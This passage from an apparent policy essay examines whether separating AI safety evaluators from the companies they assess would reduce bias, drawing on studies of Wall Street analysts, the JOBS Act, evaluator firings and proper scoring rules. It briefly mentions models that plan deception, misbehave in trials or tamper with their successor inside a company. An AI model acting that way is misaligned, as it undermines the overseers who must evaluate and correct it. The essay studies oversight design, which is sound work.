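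These findings don't show that the old bias simply moved elsewhere, because top picks did well on average and most analysts cover companies that rarely employ stock analysts, such as retailers or airlines. But AI evaluators are in much the same position as the analysts who covered banks, because any company they assess might hire them, and separating departments inside an AI company would not change that.

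### Was separation a cause?

The twelve banks received the penalties and the stricter rules at about the same time, and Corwin and his colleagues mostly credit the penalties. If they are right, an AI company could adopt every undertaking and change very little. No regulator has penalized AI companies for biased safety assessments on anything like the settlement's scale.

A later US law, the JOBS Act of April 2012, provides separate evidence. It let analysts take a larger part in initial public offerings by companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. An analyst whose bank was underwriting the offering could join bankers at pitches and talk to potential investors at the bankers' request. The law kept the limits on analysts' pay.

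*The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) compared affiliated with unaffiliated analysts, at companies the law covered and at larger ones, before and after the change. Relative to these comparison groups, affiliated analysts' first earnings forecasts for the covered companies became less accurate by 0.42% of the share price, or about 8 cents on a $20 share, and more optimistic by a similar amount. Investors who bought when these analysts began coverage lost 3% to 4% by the company's next earnings report.

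Pay rules didn't change in 2012 and there was no new round of penalties, so the extra contact is the most likely explanation for the increase in bias. Dambra and colleagues caution that their results come from small, young companies going public and may not apply to others. Their finding that contact increased bias in 2012 also doesn't prove that restricting contact reduced bias in 2003, though it does make it hard to argue that only the penalties mattered.

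Separation may still do less for AI without the fear of punishment. Larocque and her co-authors found that affiliated analysts remained biased at brokers that had rules but no penalties, though those rules were also looser.

### Are the channels the same?

Orders, money, contact, the choice of assessor and access all matter to the independence of AI safety assessments. Shares in an AI company can put more pressure on its staff than bonuses put on analysts. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its judgement calls.

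A company can also dismiss its own assessors. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. They had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The three disputed their dismissals in an open letter and said the firings might have a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

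Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and any company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But OpenAI's remaining safety staff may not know who is right either, and some may become more reluctant to raise concerns even if the company acted properly. If an outside body reviewed such dismissals, staff would have a better idea of whether raising concerns put their jobs at risk.

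AI companies can also shape the tests used to judge them, whereas the banks couldn't change how the stock market measured a company's share price. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that AI companies gain by steering tests towards what their systems do well, leaving out certain failures, and retiring tests that make them look bad. The incentive grows with the stakes, so a law that made one test decisive for release would give companies more reason to influence that test.

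Separation would have to cover test design as well as the final judgement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators record their question, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and document and justify any later change. A company could still argue for an easier test, but only before anyone knew the result.

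Some bias comes from shared beliefs rather than commercial pressure. Evaluators and company staff often agree about which dangers matter, and the same paper reports a warning that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". If everyone in the field is checking whether models can help with biological weapons, an independent evaluator may overlook other dangers that the company also missed.

### Would assessors lose the knowledge they need?

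Stock analysts could do much of their work from public accounts, whereas AI assessors need the company's help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Some of the risk depends on the company's own practices, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

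A firewall like the banks' would therefore probably make AI assessments worse. The JOBS Act evidence offers only limited reassurance. Forecasts by analysts who took part in share offerings became less accurate, even though taking part could have given them useful information. But those analysts already had the company's accounts, and an AI evaluator without inside access may have very little to work with.

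Separation doesn't have to restrict what assessors learn. Assessors could talk freely to developers, as long as the developers had no say in the assessors' pay, appointment or dismissal. The settlement's monitors worked on roughly these terms.

Even then, evaluators might not learn everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an AI audit could provide, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

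Evaluators' access also still depends on companies' promises. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed in November but argued that they fell short of that promise.

### How safety assessments differ from ratings

A bank that published a "sell" rating might lose one client's fees but could keep selling its other services, whereas an AI company that accepts a harsh safety assessment may have to hold back its main product. Separation that was barely strong enough for a bank could therefore be too weak for an AI company.

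Mistakes are also harder to detect in AI safety assessments than in stock research. Investors could compare an analyst's price target with the share price within months. But suppose an AI company estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely, compared with 99% if the company's estimate were right, so they would barely help anyone decide between the two figures.

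A new AI model may have only two or three outside evaluators, each studying a different danger, so researchers can't compare their findings the way they compared analysts' ratings of the same stock. Public information doesn't make up for this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, it rarely shows a test's precise conditions or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

Distrusting a bad safety assessment doesn't protect people from its consequences. Agrawal and Chen found that the stock market discounted ratings from conflicted analysts, and an investor who doubted a "buy" rating could avoid the stock. But an engineered epidemic would endanger people equally whether or not they had believed an AI company's overly optimistic safety report.

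These differences make biased assessments more dangerous in AI than on Wall Street, which strengthens the case for separation. They also make it much harder to tell whether separation has worked.

### Commercial pressure towards alarming results

Commercial pressure can favour alarming findings as well as reassuring ones. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that findings about frightening new abilities do well in the press and on social media, which pushes evaluators to look for them. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Developers also benefit from such findings, since a model that can plan a deception or help with a cyberattack must be quite capable. They can encourage these findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature.

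A company may therefore want evaluators to find a model's capabilities alarming and its safeguards reassuring. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator who exaggerated both the model's hacking ability and the strength of its safeguards would make it look both powerful and safe.

Leicht gives reasons to expect a bias towards alarm but does not measure it. Whether commercial pressure pushes assessments towards or away from alarm probably depends on the consequences of the finding. A company might welcome a headline about its model's hacking skills, but not if the same result meant two months of extra work before release.

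Separation would reduce the developer's influence over findings, whether towards reassurance or alarm, but evaluators would still have their own reasons to want attention. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that evaluators should not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. That would remove a direct reward for raising alarm, but evaluators might still gain publicity or donations by doing so.

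### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics object to the whole system of AI evaluation. They argue that a company building something that might kill many people should have to show that it is safe. At present, the company can usually go ahead unless someone else shows that it is dangerous. The critics think independent evaluators make this bad rule look respectable and draw money and attention away from efforts to change it.

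The objection is strongest when the evidence is unclear. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even a fully independent evaluator would give the government no grounds to act if it could not determine whether such a risk existed.

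But reversing the burden of proof would not remove the need for independence. Someone would still have to judge whether the company's evidence was good enough, and that person would face even more pressure, because the company couldn't sell the model without their approval. US drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials, but a public agency decides whether the drug is safe.

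A rule for unclear cases could also shift the burden of proof to the company without changing the evaluator's work. The same paper proposes counting "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. The burden would shift if the law then blocked the release until the company supplied the missing evidence.

Without such a rule, people may gradually take worrying results less seriously. Leicht argues that each worrying result that doesn't affect a release gets people used to ignoring the next. He wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to unrestricted release.

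### A release decision with three weeks left

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Its policy requires two months of work on extra safeguards if the model correctly answers at least 60% of 200 questions about making biological weapons. The model gets 112 right, or 56%. With 200 questions, luck could move the score by about seven points either way. The testers also suspect that better prompting would raise the score, but trying it would take two weeks and a lot of computing power.

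With no separation, the assessors report to the executive in charge of the launch, who tells them the date is fixed. Their shares and bonuses depend on the launch. Developers comment on the draft report and question the need for more tests. The assessors truthfully write that the model scored below the threshold, but leave out their doubts about prompting. The company doesn't invite any outside evaluators and puts the model on sale.

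With internal separation only, a group that did not build the model makes the judgement. A committee of the company's board appoints the group and sets its budget and the pay of its members, who receive only cash. The group keeps a record of its conversations with developers. It runs the extra tests, and the score rises to 63%. Chance could still have put the score on either side of the threshold, so the group says it can't rule out the dangerous ability and recommends the extra safeguards. The chief executive overrules the group, citing the margin of error, and nobody outside the company hears about the disagreement.

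In a second version of this case, there is also an outside evaluator, which a public agency picked by lot six months earlier for a fixed two-year term. A pooled fund pays the evaluator, which has a legal right to access the model and the test records. The evaluator runs its own version of the test, gets a score of 64%, and publishes a finding that there is insufficient evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the law blocks releases in unclear cases, the company has to add the safeguards or find better evidence. If not, the chief executive can still launch on time, but the evaluator's finding will be public.

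| Channel | No separation | Internal separation only | Internal separation plus the outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Money | Open | Partly open: no shares or launch bonus, but the company still pays the group | Closed for the evaluator |
| Contact | Open | Partly open: the group records it | Partly open: both record it |
| Choice of assessor | Open | Open: the board appoints the group, and the company can exclude outsiders | Closed for the evaluator |
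| Access | Open | Open: the company decides what outsiders see | Partly open: the evaluator has a legal right, but may not know what to ask for |

The evaluator's score is almost the same as the internal group's, but the company can't keep the evaluator's finding private or replace the evaluator. These protections would be much less useful without the legal right to access, because a company can withhold information from an evaluator without dismissing it.

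None of this guarantees the right decision. If the model is harmless, the delay costs the company two months of sales without making anyone safer.

### How to measure bias in AI assessments

The stock market gave researchers thousands of ratings to compare. In AI, someone would have to set up the comparisons deliberately.

One way to measure the effect of commercial pressure on evaluators is to assign them at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. Otherwise, a company might choose an evaluator who already sincerely thought its models were safe, and researchers could mistake that opinion for the effect of pressure. The difficulty is that developers release few models. Suppose evaluators chosen by companies approve 80% of models and evaluators assigned at random approve 60%. A study would need about 80 assessments of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that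 gap. Leading developers each release a model about every two months on average, so five of them would produce about 30 a year, and the study would take more than five years.

Having a paid and an unpaid evaluator assess the same model would be quicker, because differences between models would no longer affect the comparison. Both would need the same access, and neither should see the other's draft. But if Apollo always charged a fee and METR never did, a difference between their findings might reflect their methods instead of their funding. Ideally, the same evaluator would sometimes be paid by a company and sometimes from a pooled fund.

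A gap between assessments would still not show which one was wrong, since an evaluator funded by worried donors might lean towards alarm. Forecasts that researchers can later score would help identify the error. *Position* (2026), a paper about what AI systems should learn to aim for, notes that honest, calibrated reporting earns the best score under proper scoring rules.

A common rule of this kind squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The result is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that someone will publicly bypass a model's safeguards within six months. The table shows the average penalty the evaluator should expect for three possible forecasts.

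| Published forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (too reassuring) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% (too alarming) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

If the evaluator believes the chance is p and publishes q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The evaluator can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q equals p. The rule therefore discourages both overstating and understating the risk.

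The forecasts would have to concern events common enough to score, such as successful attacks on safeguards, serious incidents, or a model crossing a threshold in a second team's test. If an evaluator's forecasts for 50 such events averaged 10% and 15 happened rather than five, the evaluator was probably too reassuring. Researchers could then check whether evaluators were too reassuring more often when the company paid them. But good forecasts of minor incidents would not prove that an evaluator could judge the risk of a catastrophe, and companies might influence the scores by failing to report incidents.

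Evaluators could also face tests they don't recognise as tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, an idea it takes from forensic laboratories. An agency could, for example, hide a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to several evaluators, and see who found the ability and how they described it. Researchers would know the right answer without waiting for a disaster. But the agency could only hide dangers it already knew about, so a good result would not show that an evaluator could recognise a new one.
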